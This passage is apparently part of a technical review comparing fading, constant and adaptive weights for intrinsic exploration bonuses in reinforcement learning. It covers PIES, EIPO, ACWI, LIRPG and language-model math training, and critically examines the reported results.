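Agents with the fading bonus did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus's weight approached zero and never recovered in the second half of training. During that half they trained on the game's score alone, so their objective had the right optimum, but they still ended below agents with a constant RND bonus. Forbes and colleagues conclude that PIES can preserve the optimal policy or make effective use of the bonus, but struggles to do both.

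Forbes and colleagues did 20 runs with the fading bonus and 20 with the constant one, and their plots show the error on the mean. The difference between the two bonuses has a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The collapse is clearer evidence than the final comparison, because it happened within the same runs and coincided with the end of the fade.

Forbes and colleagues tested one fade shape and one end point, so their result does not show that every fade would fail. Their fading agents also received a weight that averaged a quarter of the constant one. A fade over 90% of the run, or one that stopped at a small positive weight, might have done better.

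During the first half, a PIES agent is an RND agent with a smaller weight, which is a simpler explanation for the early success than the schedule. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the standard weight of 1 was too high to begin with. A variant of their own method, ADOPS, supports this, since it learned faster when they halved the starting weight. The agents were also sensitive to the size of the task reward, and did significantly worse when the researchers didn't divide the game's score by 1,000 before training.

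### How much do the size and speed of the bonus matter?

In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) measured this sensitivity directly in two small environments. In DeepSea, the agent starts at the top left of an N × N grid and moves down one row per step, going left or right. It earns 1 for reaching the bottom right corner, which requires going right at every step, but receives a small penalty for each move right. For N = 10, an agent acting at random reaches that corner about once in 1,000 episodes.

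In Hallway, the agent walks along a corridor to a goal, earns 1 on arrival, and earns 1 more each time it stays there for ten steps. The corridor may continue past the goal into empty cells, and a novelty bonus draws the agent into them. Hallway therefore requires the agent to stop exploring, unlike DeepSea, where exploration leads to the reward.

The researchers trained two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with several bonuses. They tested nine bonus weights from 0.01 to 100 in DeepSea with N = 10 and in a Hallway with ten cells before the goal and ten after it. In DeepSea, the agents performed worst with large weights. In Hallway, weights at either end of the range prevented any significant learning, and a small change in the weight could determine whether an agent learned at all.

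Results at a weight of 1 also show that a good setting for one task can be harmful in another. The table gives A2C's average return over all of training. In the Hallway rows, the number is how many cells are on each side of the goal.

| Task | No bonus | Count bonus | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, N = 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| DeepSea, N = 14 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| DeepSea, N = 24 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
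| Hallway, 10 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.57 | −0.07 |
| Hallway, 30 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.64 | −0.12 |

The count bonus was essential in DeepSea with N = 14 and harmful in the longer Hallway. The value of 0.85 in the short Hallway is well below the 1.8 that an agent earns by walking to the goal and staying there. An agent that instead steps back and forth next to the goal earns exactly 0.85 under the task's rules. Schäfer and colleagues report that most of their agents learned this behaviour, presumably because staying has a small penalty and the agents rarely discovered that it earns more overall.

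The researchers varied how quickly the bonuses faded with experience. For count-based bonuses, they set the amount each visit added to the count to values between 0.01 and 100. For prediction-error bonuses, they set the predictor's learning rate to values between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³. Bonuses that faded slowly disrupted training, and those that vanished quickly didn't encourage enough exploration. A2C tolerated a wider range of fading speeds than PPO.

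For the count bonus, this test may measure the effect of the bonus's size more than the effect of how fast it declines. If the count starts at zero and each visit adds c, the bonus after n visits is 1/√(cn), which is the ordinary bonus multiplied by 1/√c. Raising c from 0.01 to 100 would then have the same effect as lowering the bonus weight from 10 to 0.1, and the shape of the decline would not change. Changing a predictor's learning rate does change the shape, but it also changes the total bonus.

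Schäfer and colleagues trained five runs per setting and gave 95% confidence intervals. Their main measure averages the returns from 100 evaluations spread over training, so a low score can come from slow learning, a poor final policy, or both. It therefore can't show whether the bonus faded too early or too late.

One way to avoid choosing a fade schedule is to train two policies. The first explores with the bonus, and the second learns from the same experience using only the task reward. Even with a finite training budget, the bonus therefore doesn't bias the second policy's objective, however large its weight. This approach was less sensitive than single-policy agents to the bonus weight and the speed of fading, and in some tasks it needed up to 40% fewer episodes than the best of them. But in DeepSea with N = 14, A2C with a count bonus averaged 0.94 with a single policy and only 0.65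 with two. The second policy learns from actions it might not have chosen itself, and learning became unstable when the two policies diverged. Penalizing the difference between them reduced the instability.

### Four schedules in language-model training

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) directly compared schedules of different shapes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, to solve mathematics problems. The model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program checks the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

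Counting visits doesn't work well here. When the researchers turned each solution into a short code and counted how often each code occurred, most solutions fell into the same few codes. They used the model's own surprise instead. The bonus B is the average of −log π over the tokens of a solution, where π is the probability the model gave to each token. The shaped reward is

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB),

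where ω is the bonus weight, α scales the bonus and κ limits its size. With the settings κ = 3 and α = 1, a weight of 1 gives a right answer at most 1.33 and a wrong answer at most −0.67.

With this limit, even a full-weight bonus can never make a wrong answer worth more than a right one, so the danger differs from that in the two-loop example. A lasting bonus mainly keeps the model's answers varied when it could already have settled on reliable ones. Consistent with this, the entropy of the model's policy kept fluctuating with a constant weight but was more stable with a staircase schedule.

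Dai and colleagues trained models for 300 steps under each schedule and tested them on four sets of competition and textbook problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For AIME, an American competition with very hard questions, it gives the average of the 2024 and 2025 results.

| Bonus weight | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME, both years | Average of the four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.9 | 48.2 |
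| Constant | 85.1 | 64.5 | 21.6 | 48.2 |
| Linear | 85.4 | 66.1 | 21.7 | 48.7 |
| Cosine | 86.7 | 68.1 | 22.0 | 49.7 |
| Staircase | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.4 | 50.6 |

The constant bonus produced no gain on average, and every schedule that reduced the bonus over time did better. Dai and colleagues conclude that decay is necessary and that strong early exploration is crucial. They think the linear and cosine schedules weakened the bonus too soon.

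The differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. Each AIME edition has 30 questions, and the model answered each one 16 times. Chance variation in those 480 answers alone gives a standard error of up to about 2 percentage points, and variation between training runs would add to it. On one of the two editions, the constant bonus scored 22.3, ahead of the linear and cosine schedules. The staircase's 2.4-point gain over no bonus is also probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose that schedule for their main results after comparing schedules on the same test problems.

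The comparison doesn't separate timing from amount either. A constant weight gives more total bonus than any fade from the same starting point. Linear and cosine fades of equal length have the same average weight if they share the same end points, so the gap of 1.0 between them would then reflect timing. But Dai and colleagues draw the curves without giving formulas, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

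The training algorithm, GRPO, may also have favoured ending the bonus abruptly. It generates eight answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, they score zero without a bonus and the model doesn't change. With a bonus, the only differences in reward come from the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight, so a weight of 0.01 pushes the model almost as hard as a weight of 1. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the bonus's effect does shrink with its weight. A linear or cosine fade would therefore act much like a constant bonus on the easiest and hardest questions until the very end, while a staircase would remove the bonus from all questions at once. This follows from the formula, but the comparison of schedules can't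 show how much it contributed to the results.

Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus with no schedule. They trained a critic with several output heads, each on a different random part of the data, and added a bonus for disagreement between the heads. The bonus's weight stayed constant, but the average disagreement fell steadily during training as the heads were trained on more similar solutions. Average accuracy was 48.6 with 16 heads, 46.6 with two heads, and 46.5 with ordinary PPO. Again, these results come from runs that were not repeated.

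### Fading against a constant weight

Pham and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between a fading and a constant bonus. Their bonus rewards actions that are common in the agent's best past episodes. They tested it on ten Atari games, with scores scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The median score across games was 156.6% when the bonus faded linearly over the whole run, 154.9% when its weight stayed constant, and 152.6% for PPO without the bonus.

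These figures come from one run per game. In three sets of runs, the median score with the bonus minus the matching score without it was +4.0, −43.2 and +51.1 points, so a gap of 1.7 points between schedules is very weak evidence of a real difference. Pham and colleagues say the comparison doesn't show that the fade is essential over this length of training.

The size of the bonus had a much larger effect in their tests. With a linear fade, starting weights of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 gave medians between 153.8% and 156.6%. A starting weight of 1 gave 143.9%, and a weight of 2 gave 99.5%, as the bonus came to dominate the task reward.

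In the one comparison here with equal average weights, a constant weight of 0.5 scored 154.9% and a fade from 1 to 0 scored 143.9%. With one run per game, this doesn't establish that constant weights are better, but it doesn't support the idea that fading helps beyond reducing the total weight. Ma's simulated robots also did well with a small constant entropy bonus.

Fading made a large difference when the bonus was wrong. Pham and colleagues built 120 small problems in which they could calculate the learning exactly, and reversed the bonus so that it favoured bad actions, with a starting weight of 2. On their scale of progress, learning without the bonus reached 0.995. The other results were:

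| Schedule | Final progress |
|---|---|
| Constant weight | −0.80 |
| Linear fade over 100 updates | 0.932 |
| Linear fade over 40 updates | 0.990 |

Chance is a minor concern because the calculations are exact and the 95% interval for the constant weight runs only from −0.87 to −0.74. The difference between the two fades directly measures finite-budget bias. The longer fade left the agent less time to recover and gave it two and a half times as much misleading bonus. Since this bonus led to no useful exploration, the shorter fade had no disadvantage.

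## Can the agent's own progress set the bonus weight?

A fixed schedule sets the fade before anyone knows how hard the task is or whether the bonus steers the agent in the right direction. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, see this as the main weakness of the fixed schedule in PIES, which needs to fade good advice slowly and bad advice quickly. The alternative is to measure the agent's progress during training and use it to set the bonus weight.

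A feedback rule of this kind needs a signal of progress, such as the extrinsic return. It also needs bounds, because too large a weight can make the agent neglect the task reward. The weight also has to settle, but it affects the agent's behaviour and therefore the return used to set it, so a badly designed rule can make the weight oscillate or get stuck.

### EIPO: a comparison with an agent that has no bonus

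Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) measures progress against a second policy that trains on the task reward alone. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, start from a constraint. The agent should maximize its shaped return J_{E+I}, but only among policies whose extrinsic return J_E equals the best possible:

maximize J_{E+I}(π) subject to J_E(π) = max J_E.

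If an agent could solve this exactly, the bonus would only choose between policies that are already optimal for the task. But the best possible extrinsic return is unknown, so Chen and colleagues replace it with the return of an extrinsic-only policy π_E that trains alongside. They also turn the constraint into a penalty, using a standard technique called Lagrangian duality. The mixed policy π, which does receive the bonus, maximizes

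J_{E+I}(π) + α(J_E(π) − J_E(π_E)),

where the multiplier α is at least zero. The mixed policy can't change π_E's return, so this amounts to training on (1 + α)r_ext + r_int. Dividing a reward by a constant doesn't change the best policy, so α gives the bonus a weight of 1/(1 + α). At the starting value of α = 0.5, the weight is 0.67.

The multiplier follows the difference between the two policies:

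α ← α − 0.005 · (J_E(π) − J_E(π_E)).

If the mixed policy earns less extrinsic return than π_E, α rises and the bonus weight falls. If it earns more, α falls and the bonus weight rises. In the two-loop example, the extrinsic-only policy chooses loop A and earns 10, while the mixed policy chooses loop B and earns 8. Each update then raises α by 0.01. After about 350 updates, α passes 4, the bonus weight drops below 0.2, and the mixed policy switches to loop A. Both policies now earn 10, so α stops rising.

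EIPO alternates between two stages because collecting separate experience for each policy would double the amount needed. In one stage the extrinsic-only policy acts and the mixed policy learns from the resulting experience, and in the other they swap roles. EIPO changes stage when the current objective stops improving, and updates α each time the mixed policy's learning stage ends. Switching at every iteration worked worse, perhaps because neither policy then trained for long enough. Each policy's update corrects for the other policy having chosen the actions, but this works only while the two behave similarly. Sharing experience also lets the extrinsic-only policy learn about rewards that the bonus helped to find, so the standard of comparison rises when exploration succeeds.

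Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO in a small maze. A location at the top gave a reward of 1 for each step the agent spent there, while dots that appeared at random places along a bottom corridor kept producing RND bonuses. The plain RND agent was drawn to the dots and did worse than an agent without a bonus. EIPO did better than both. The multiplier fell for the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the reward, and rose after about a million steps.

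### EIPO on Atari

The main test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method on each. Most runs lasted 49 million frames. Chen and colleagues report how often a random run of one method beats a random run of another on the same game, counting ties as half. RND beat PPO without a bonus 49% of the time, no better than chance. EIPO with the RND bonus beat PPO 65% of the time, with a 95% interval of 62% to 67%, and it beat RND with a linearly fading weight 59% of the time.

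These percentages ignore the size of each win. The average scores show how much it varies:

| Game | No bonus | RND | RND, linear fade | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

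In James Bond, the constant bonus greatly hurt performance, and EIPO avoided this harm. In Gopher, EIPO lost the bonus's entire gain. The linear fade collapsed on Montezuma's Revenge for Forbes and colleagues but not in this comparison, perhaps because this version stops at a preset minimum weight, which need not be zero.

On the 30 games where RND had beaten PPO, the median score relative to PPO was 1.22 for RND, 1.13 for EIPO and 1.04 for the linear fade. Choosing games by RND's success favours RND, so these scores probably overstate its lead over EIPO.

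The multiplier α rose over training in most games, which matches the usual advice to explore first, but it fell in some. In Carnival, EIPO's score jumped late in training while α was falling, which gave the bonus more weight. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good balance has to change during training and differ between games. Their evidence is suggestive, but EIPO also trains two policies on shared data and rescales the game's score, which makes the effect of the changing weight hard to isolate. In separate tests, rescaling the score helped RND only slightly, and a method with two policies but no constraint did no better than RND with rescaled scores.

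EIPO's constraint requires little when the extrinsic-only policy is poor. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) points out that a mixed policy that meets the constraint is optimal if the extrinsic-only policy is optimal. On 29 simulated robot tasks with hand-designed extra rewards, EIPO beat training on the task reward alone but not training on the extra rewards alone. The extrinsic-only policy often did badly on these tasks, so matching it was a weak requirement.

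Lee and colleagues compare the mixed policy with one trained only on the extra reward. Their method outperformed all the others on the 29 tasks, but they give no guarantee that it converges to the optimal policy. The two-loop example shows why it might not. A policy trained only on the bonus chooses loop B and earns 8. A mixed policy in loop B earns the same, so the comparison does not raise α.

### A sigmoid schedule driven by return

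Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler signal, the return itself. They train teams of agents that share one task reward. The bonus weight in training iteration k is

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · σ(κ(R_target − R)),

where R is a running average of the team's return and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When the return is far below the target, the weight is close to β_max. When it is far above, the weight is close to β_min. The constant κ sets how sharply the weight changes in between.

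Oh and colleagues prove that the weight settles at a single value if

κ(β_max − β_min) · S/4 < 1,

where S is the largest change in the team's eventual return per unit change in the weight. The proof assumes that the policy has nearly finished adapting to the current weight before the weight moves again. Under this condition, each trip around the loop from weight to return and back shrinks any difference from the settled value.

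The condition rules out cases where a team gets stuck at a low return. Suppose κ = 0.01, the target is 400, the weight can range from 0.1 to 0.5, and a team earns 800 if the weight is below 0.3 but nothing if it is above. If the team starts with a return of 0, the formula gives a weight of 0.49 and the return stays at 0, even though a team already earning 800 would get a weight of 0.11 and keep earning 800.

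Oh and colleagues confirm the condition numerically only on simulated battles (SMAX), where returns are below 1. For the condition to hold with the settings for their corridor task, a change of 0.1 in the weight would have to change the return by less than 100 points. This would be hard to check because returns on that task differed by hundreds of points between runs of the same method.

The full method also adjusts the weight for each agent, using the ratio of the squared mean of the agent's bonus to that square plus the bonus's variance. Agents with steadier bonuses get up to twice the common weight, and agents with noisier ones get as little as a tenth of it. The table gives average returns over ten runs. The last column applies the formula to a return of zero, which is R's starting value, and to the full method's final return.

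| Task | No bonus | Constant 0.1 | Sigmoid alone | Full method | Common weight, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −1,477 | −259 | −552 | 190 | 0.49, 0.46 |
| Tag | 3,622 | 3,542 | 3,392 | 4,930 | 0.50, 0.15 |
| Battle, 8 agents | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.591 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Battle, 27 agents | 0.430 | 0.449 | 0.141 | 0.447 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Ant | 1,659 | 2,509 | 2,583 | 2,940 | 0.50, 0.05 |
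| Ant with ball | 830 | 1,540 | 1,690 | 1,846 | 0.50, 0.05 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,720 | 2,746 | 2,762 | 2,870 | 0.50, 0.05 |

The sigmoid schedule alone was not clearly better than a constant weight of 0.1 on any task, and was much worse in the larger battle. Most of the full method's advantage therefore seems to come from the adjustment for each agent, or from combining that adjustment with the schedule.

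In the two battles, the weight barely moves because the targets are 1.5 and 3, returns never reach 1, and κ is too small for such differences to matter. On the corridor, the formula leaves the weight near its maximum, but Oh and colleagues describe it as close to the floor late in training. That would require a return well above the target of 400, so the return in the formula may be on a different scale from the one in their results.

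The rule doesn't remove tuning either, since the designer still chooses a floor, a ceiling, a target and κ for each kind of task. The target needs little tuning, because any value from 200 to 1,000 gave a positive average return on the corridor.

### A separate weight for each state

EIPO and the sigmoid apply one rule to all states, although exploration may be finished in one room and barely begun in the next. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to give each state its own weight w(s), between 0.1 and 2. Their method, ACWI, trains the policy on

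r_ext + 0.001 · w(s) · I,

where I is based on ICM's prediction error. They subtract the batch's average error, divide by its standard deviation and set negative results to zero, so only transitions that are more surprising than average earn a bonus.

The network adjusts w(s) to increase the correlation between w(s) · I and the discounted extrinsic return that follows. A state gets a higher weight if surprise there tends to come before reward. A small penalty pulls the weights towards 1.

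Nguyen and Nguyen compared ACWI with PPO and with ICM at five fixed weights, on five MiniGrid tasks with five runs each. ACWI was among the best methods on the four tasks that required using keys or opening doors, and it learned faster early on. It had no clear advantage on the fifth, a large empty room. ACWI multiplies its bonus by an extra factor of 0.001, which makes the bonus very small. If the fixed-weight agents did not use this factor, the comparison also reflects a large difference in bonus size.

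On two of the door tasks, the weights spread out during training and then fell towards 0.1. Nguyen and Nguyen interpret this as a shift from exploring to exploiting, but the training objective doesn't explain the drop. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged, so the correlation depends only on the relative sizes of the weights across states, and the penalty pushes weights towards 1. The drop may therefore not occur in other tasks.

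### Learning whether advice is worth following

Satsangi and Behboudian replace the fading weight in PIES with a choice at the start of each episode. The agent follows either the task values it has learned from the extrinsic reward or the values it has learned from the advice. The choice is a two-armed bandit problem, with the episode's return as the reward.

Ordinary bandit methods do badly here because they assume that an arm's average reward doesn't change. The task values start out useless and improve with training, while mediocre advice helps immediately. In one test, the advice arm gave an average reward of 0.5, and the other arm's reward started at 0 and rose by 0.01 per pull to a ceiling of up to 0.95. A method that usually picks the arm with the best record stayed with the advice even when the other arm would eventually have given a much higher reward.

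Lazy PIES, the simplest of the three remedies, picks each arm with equal probability until the advice arm's average return falls below the task-value arm's, then drops the advice permanently. It never drops the task values. If the rising arm in the test had a ceiling of 0.75 and there were no noise, its return would overtake the advice arm's after 50 pulls, but its average return would not catch up until about 110 pulls. Because the agent splits its pulls evenly between the two arms, it would drop the advice after roughly 220 episodes.

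The other two versions forecast each arm's future returns with a neural network that can only predict rising returns. Racing PIES drops the advice when even an optimistic forecast for it is below a cautious estimate for the task values. UCB-PIES picks the arm with the highest optimistic forecast. Both assume that an arm's expected return never falls as the agent uses it more, and that it doesn't depend on how often the agent uses the other arm. The second assumption conflicts with the purpose of advice, because advice speeds up learning only if the experience from following it improves the task values.

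In a 20-by-20 grid, all three versions learned faster with good advice and recovered from advice that pointed away from the goal. Lazy PIES dropped the bad advice almost at once. In a harder case, the advice led to a nearby goal worth 5 instead of a distant one worth 100. UCB-PIES found the better goal almost as quickly as an agent without advice, Racing PIES took longer, and the ordinary bandit method kept following the advice.

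### Does the weight reach zero?

| Rule | Weight before any reward | Lowest weight allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EIPO | Near 0.67 | Above 0 for any finite α |
| Sigmoid | 0.13 to 0.50, depending on the task | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| ACWI | Near 1, times 0.001 | 0.1, times 0.001 |
| Lazy PIES | Advice in half of episodes | 0, once the agent drops the advice |

Only the bandit rule can bring the weight to exactly zero. After the agent drops the advice, it acts on its task values alone, so the rule preserves the optimal policy in the limit if the underlying algorithm converges. An agent that never drops the advice keeps following it in half of all episodes. Satsangi and Behboudian argue that an agent never drops the advice only if the advice is optimal.

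The other rules settle at a plateau, which is harmless if it lies below the threshold at which the task reward determines the best policy. EIPO searches for that threshold by raising α as long as the bonus reduces extrinsic return. In the two-loop example, α stops just above 4, which is enough for the task reward to determine the best policy. Under an entropy bonus, every positive weight reduces extrinsic return, so α would have to rise forever, though more and more slowly.

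How quickly the bonus fades also depends on how fast α can rise. Chen and colleagues limit the derivative of α to between −0.05 and 0.05. If they apply this limit before multiplying by the step size of 0.005, α can change by at most 0.00025 per update. With 3,000 iterations and at most one update every two iterations, α could then rise from 0.5 to at most 0.875, and the bonus would keep a weight of at least 0.53. If they apply the limit after multiplying, α can rise much further.

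In Chen and colleagues' tests with ICM, a plateau did harm. ICM's bonus conflicted strongly with the score in the driving game Enduro, and EIPO did worse than PPO, which they attribute to EIPO's inability to turn the bonus off completely. *CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) uses a similar multiplier λ, with a constraint that it adjusts as the agent learns. Its bonus weight is 1/max(λ, 1), so it too approaches zero only if λ grows without limit.

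Oh and colleagues deliberately keep the sigmoid's floor above zero so that exploration never stops. Their theorem guarantees that the weight settles, but not that the resulting policy is optimal for the task. With a floor of 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound from the second section allows a loss of up to five times the largest per-step bonus, however long training lasts.

Even with a positive weight, the bonus vanishes if the intrinsic reward itself fades. This may partly offset the sigmoid's positive weight, because Oh and colleagues saw their intrinsic reward decline as the agents ran out of new places to explore. ACWI's bonus doesn't fade this way, because ACWI divides the intrinsic reward by the batch's standard deviation, which cancels the fading. But at ACWI's lowest weight, a transition two standard deviations more surprising than average earns only 0.0002, less than the 0.0007 per step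 that kept the agent at the noisy television.

### When the agent has found no reward

Progress-based rules get little information in the tasks that most need a bonus. An agent watching a noisy television and an agent searching a new corridor both have a return of zero, so the sigmoid gives both nearly the highest weight available. In EIPO, the mixed and extrinsic-only policies both get no extrinsic reward, so α should change only through estimation errors. ACWI's correlation is zero whatever the weights are, and the penalty keeps them near 1. Nguyen and Nguyen saw this in the large empty room, where ACWI behaved like a fixed weight until the agent first reached the goal.

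Keeping the bonus on is a sensible default because it avoids the failure of a schedule that ends too early. But what the agent explores then depends entirely on the bonus. EIPO escaped the distracting dots in its maze partly because the reward was not hard to find, and an agent without a bonus did nearly as well.

The first reward can also make the agent drop good advice. Suppose the advice leads to the goal in 10% of episodes and the untrained task values do so in 1%. Lazy PIES uses each half of the time, so the task values have a 9% chance of succeeding first. If they do, the advice has the lower average and the agent drops it permanently. Satsangi and Behboudian acknowledge that an unlucky sample can eliminate good advice, and the forecasts in the other two versions are meant to make this less likely.

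Unlike more training, a finer measure of progress can solve this problem. *RetroAgent* (2026) scores each attempt for how far it got, even if it failed, and gives an intrinsic reward only for the amount by which the score exceeds the best average success rate that any group of attempts has reached so far on the same task. Failures that come closer to success therefore earn more, and the baseline rises as the agent improves. If scores and success rates both run from 0 to 1, the reward reaches zero once every attempt in some group has succeeded. Before the first success the baseline is zero, so any attempt with a positive score earns a reward, and where this leads the agent depends on whether the scores measure real progress.

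## Do learned intrinsic rewards fade?

EIPO and similar rules adjust the weight of a bonus whose formula a designer has fixed. A system can also learn the intrinsic reward, usually by training a neural network to produce rewards that raise the agent's extrinsic return. Nothing in that objective makes the learned reward shrink, because it depends on how well the agent does at the task, not on the size of the intrinsic reward. In published experiments, the part of the learned reward that encourages exploration sometimes disappears, but the reward as a whole usually remains.

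### The optimal reward problem

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward function for a particular agent. The definition takes an agent with its learning algorithm, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is the candidate that gives the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it. If fitness is the total extrinsic reward, this is the candidate that leads the agent to the highest expected extrinsic return over its lifetime.

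An agent that could instantly find the best policy for any reward would need only the extrinsic reward. Real agents have limited memory, computation and experience. According to the survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), Sorg and colleagues concluded in 2010 that a limited agent can do worse at the task when it optimizes the extrinsic reward than when it optimizes a different one.

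Some agents have limitations that require a reward that never fades. Suppose an agent plans only five steps ahead and stands ten steps from a goal worth 1. Every route it considers earns nothing, so it has no reason to prefer one. If it also earns 0.01 for each step towards the goal, it walks straight there. This agent plans but does not learn, so it needs the extra reward on every trip.

The best reward function also depends on the length of the agent's lifetime. Suppose one arm of a slot machine always pays 0.6, and an untried arm either pays 1 every time, with probability 0.2, or never pays. Trying the new arm once loses 0.4 on average compared with pulling the known arm, and gains an average of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for each pull that remains afterward, so it is worthwhile only if more than five pulls remain. The best reward function therefore encourages the agent to try the new arm in a lifetime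 of 100 pulls and discourages this in a lifetime of five.

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Eating removed hunger for one step, but only worked when the agent was not thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Each function gave a fixed reward for each combination of hunger and thirst.

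Many of these reward functions beat every reward that depended on hunger alone, although drinking doesn't directly increase fitness. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. With much larger penalties, the agent was thirsty less often but had lower fitness because it spent too much time drinking. The researchers chose the best learning rate and exploration rate for each reward function separately, so poor tuning of the hunger-only rewards doesn't explain the gap.

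The thirst penalty stayed the same size from the first step to the last. Every candidate was constant over time, so the experiment can't show that a fading penalty would have done worse. But Singh, Lewis and Barto deliberately did not require the agent to end up with the policy the extrinsic reward implies. They contrast their approach with a 2008 method by Uchibe and Doya, which combines intrinsic and extrinsic rewards and uses special algorithms to guarantee that the agent reaches that policy in the limit.

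### LIRPG: learning the reward through the policy update

Trying every candidate is impossible when the reward function is a neural network. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with a gradient. Their algorithm, LIRPG, trains a policy with parameters θ on the reward r_ext + λ · r_η, where r_η is an intrinsic reward with its own parameters η and λ is its weight. Each iteration has two steps:

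1. The agent plays an episode and updates its policy to raise the shaped return: θ′ = θ + α∇J_{ext+int}(θ), where α is the step size.
2. The algorithm works out how a small change in η would have changed θ′, and how that change would have affected the extrinsic return J_ext. The chain rule combines the two effects, ∇_η J_ext = ∇_θ′ J_ext · ∇_η θ′, and η moves in that direction.

The second step should use an episode played with the new policy. To save experience, LIRPG reuses the old episode and corrects for the difference in action probabilities between the two policies.

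A small example shows why this procedure does not make the reward fade. Suppose a softmax agent in a single state chooses between two actions, one worth Δ more than the other, and picks the better one with probability p. Let r_η be one adjustable number per action. With exact gradients and small steps, the chain rule raises the better action's intrinsic reward in proportion to

2αλΔ · p²(1 − p)²

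and lowers the other's by the same amount. At p = 0.99 this change is about 640 times smaller than at p = 0.5, but it never reverses. The intrinsic reward grows while the agent is learning and then stays where it is. It does no harm in this example because it favours the action that the task favours.

In the Atari experiments, LIRPG anneals the step size for η linearly to zero over 50 million steps. This freezes the learned reward without shrinking it, and λ stays constant. At the end of good runs, Zheng, Oh and Singh collected 100,000 more steps with the final policy and reward function. The intrinsic reward for most actions still varied widely from state to state, and the agent chose actions with high intrinsic reward more often.

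The bound from the second section limits how much return an agent can lose to such a lasting reward. LIRPG keeps r_η between −1 and 1, so the best policy for the shaped reward loses at most 2λ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and the values of λ that the researchers tried, from 0.003 to 0.05, the maximum loss is between 0.6 and 10 points of discounted return. The game's reward per step also lies between −1 and 1. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because the algorithm trains the reward to raise extrinsic return.

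On 15 Atari games with five runs each, A2C with LIRPG beat plain A2C on every game, and by more than 10% on nine. The comparison somewhat favours LIRPG because the researchers reported its best results from a search over λ and one other setting, but kept A2C at its default settings. LIRPG also beat a constant bonus for staying alive on 13 of the games.

A second set of experiments used five simulated robots that received their extrinsic reward only every 20 steps. LIRPG, this time without tuning for each task, did better than PPO on four robots and worse on the fifth. The researchers also tried updating the policy with the learned reward alone. This did about as well as using both rewards on three robots, worse on one and better on one. A designer could not fade out the intrinsic reward in that version, since the policy would have nothing to learn from.

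### Rewards learned over whole lifetimes

LIRPG trains its intrinsic reward on how one policy update affects an episode's return, so it can't learn that a poor episode now may bring better ones later. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) instead used the lifetime return, the total extrinsic reward across all of an agent's episodes.

Their reward function is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. It receives the agent's whole history, including states, actions, extrinsic rewards and the ends of episodes. Each lifetime starts with a randomly initialized policy, which trains on the learned reward alone, and only the reward network carries over to the next lifetime. Computing the exact gradient requires tracing the effect of each reward through thousands of policy updates. The algorithm therefore traces it through only a limited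 number of updates and uses a second network to estimate the extrinsic return in the rest of the lifetime.

Because the learned reward depends on the agent's history, it can start as a novelty bonus and later change. In a set of empty rooms, the agent had a lifetime of 200 episodes to exploit a hidden goal that stayed in one place throughout. Before the agent found the goal, the learned reward favoured places it had not visited. Afterwards, the reward led the agent back to the goal and no longer encouraged exploration, even if the agent had found the goal early. A count bonus and ICM kept drawing agents to other places after they had found the goal. The reward network could stop encouraging exploration sooner because it had learned from earlier lifetimes that there was only one goal.

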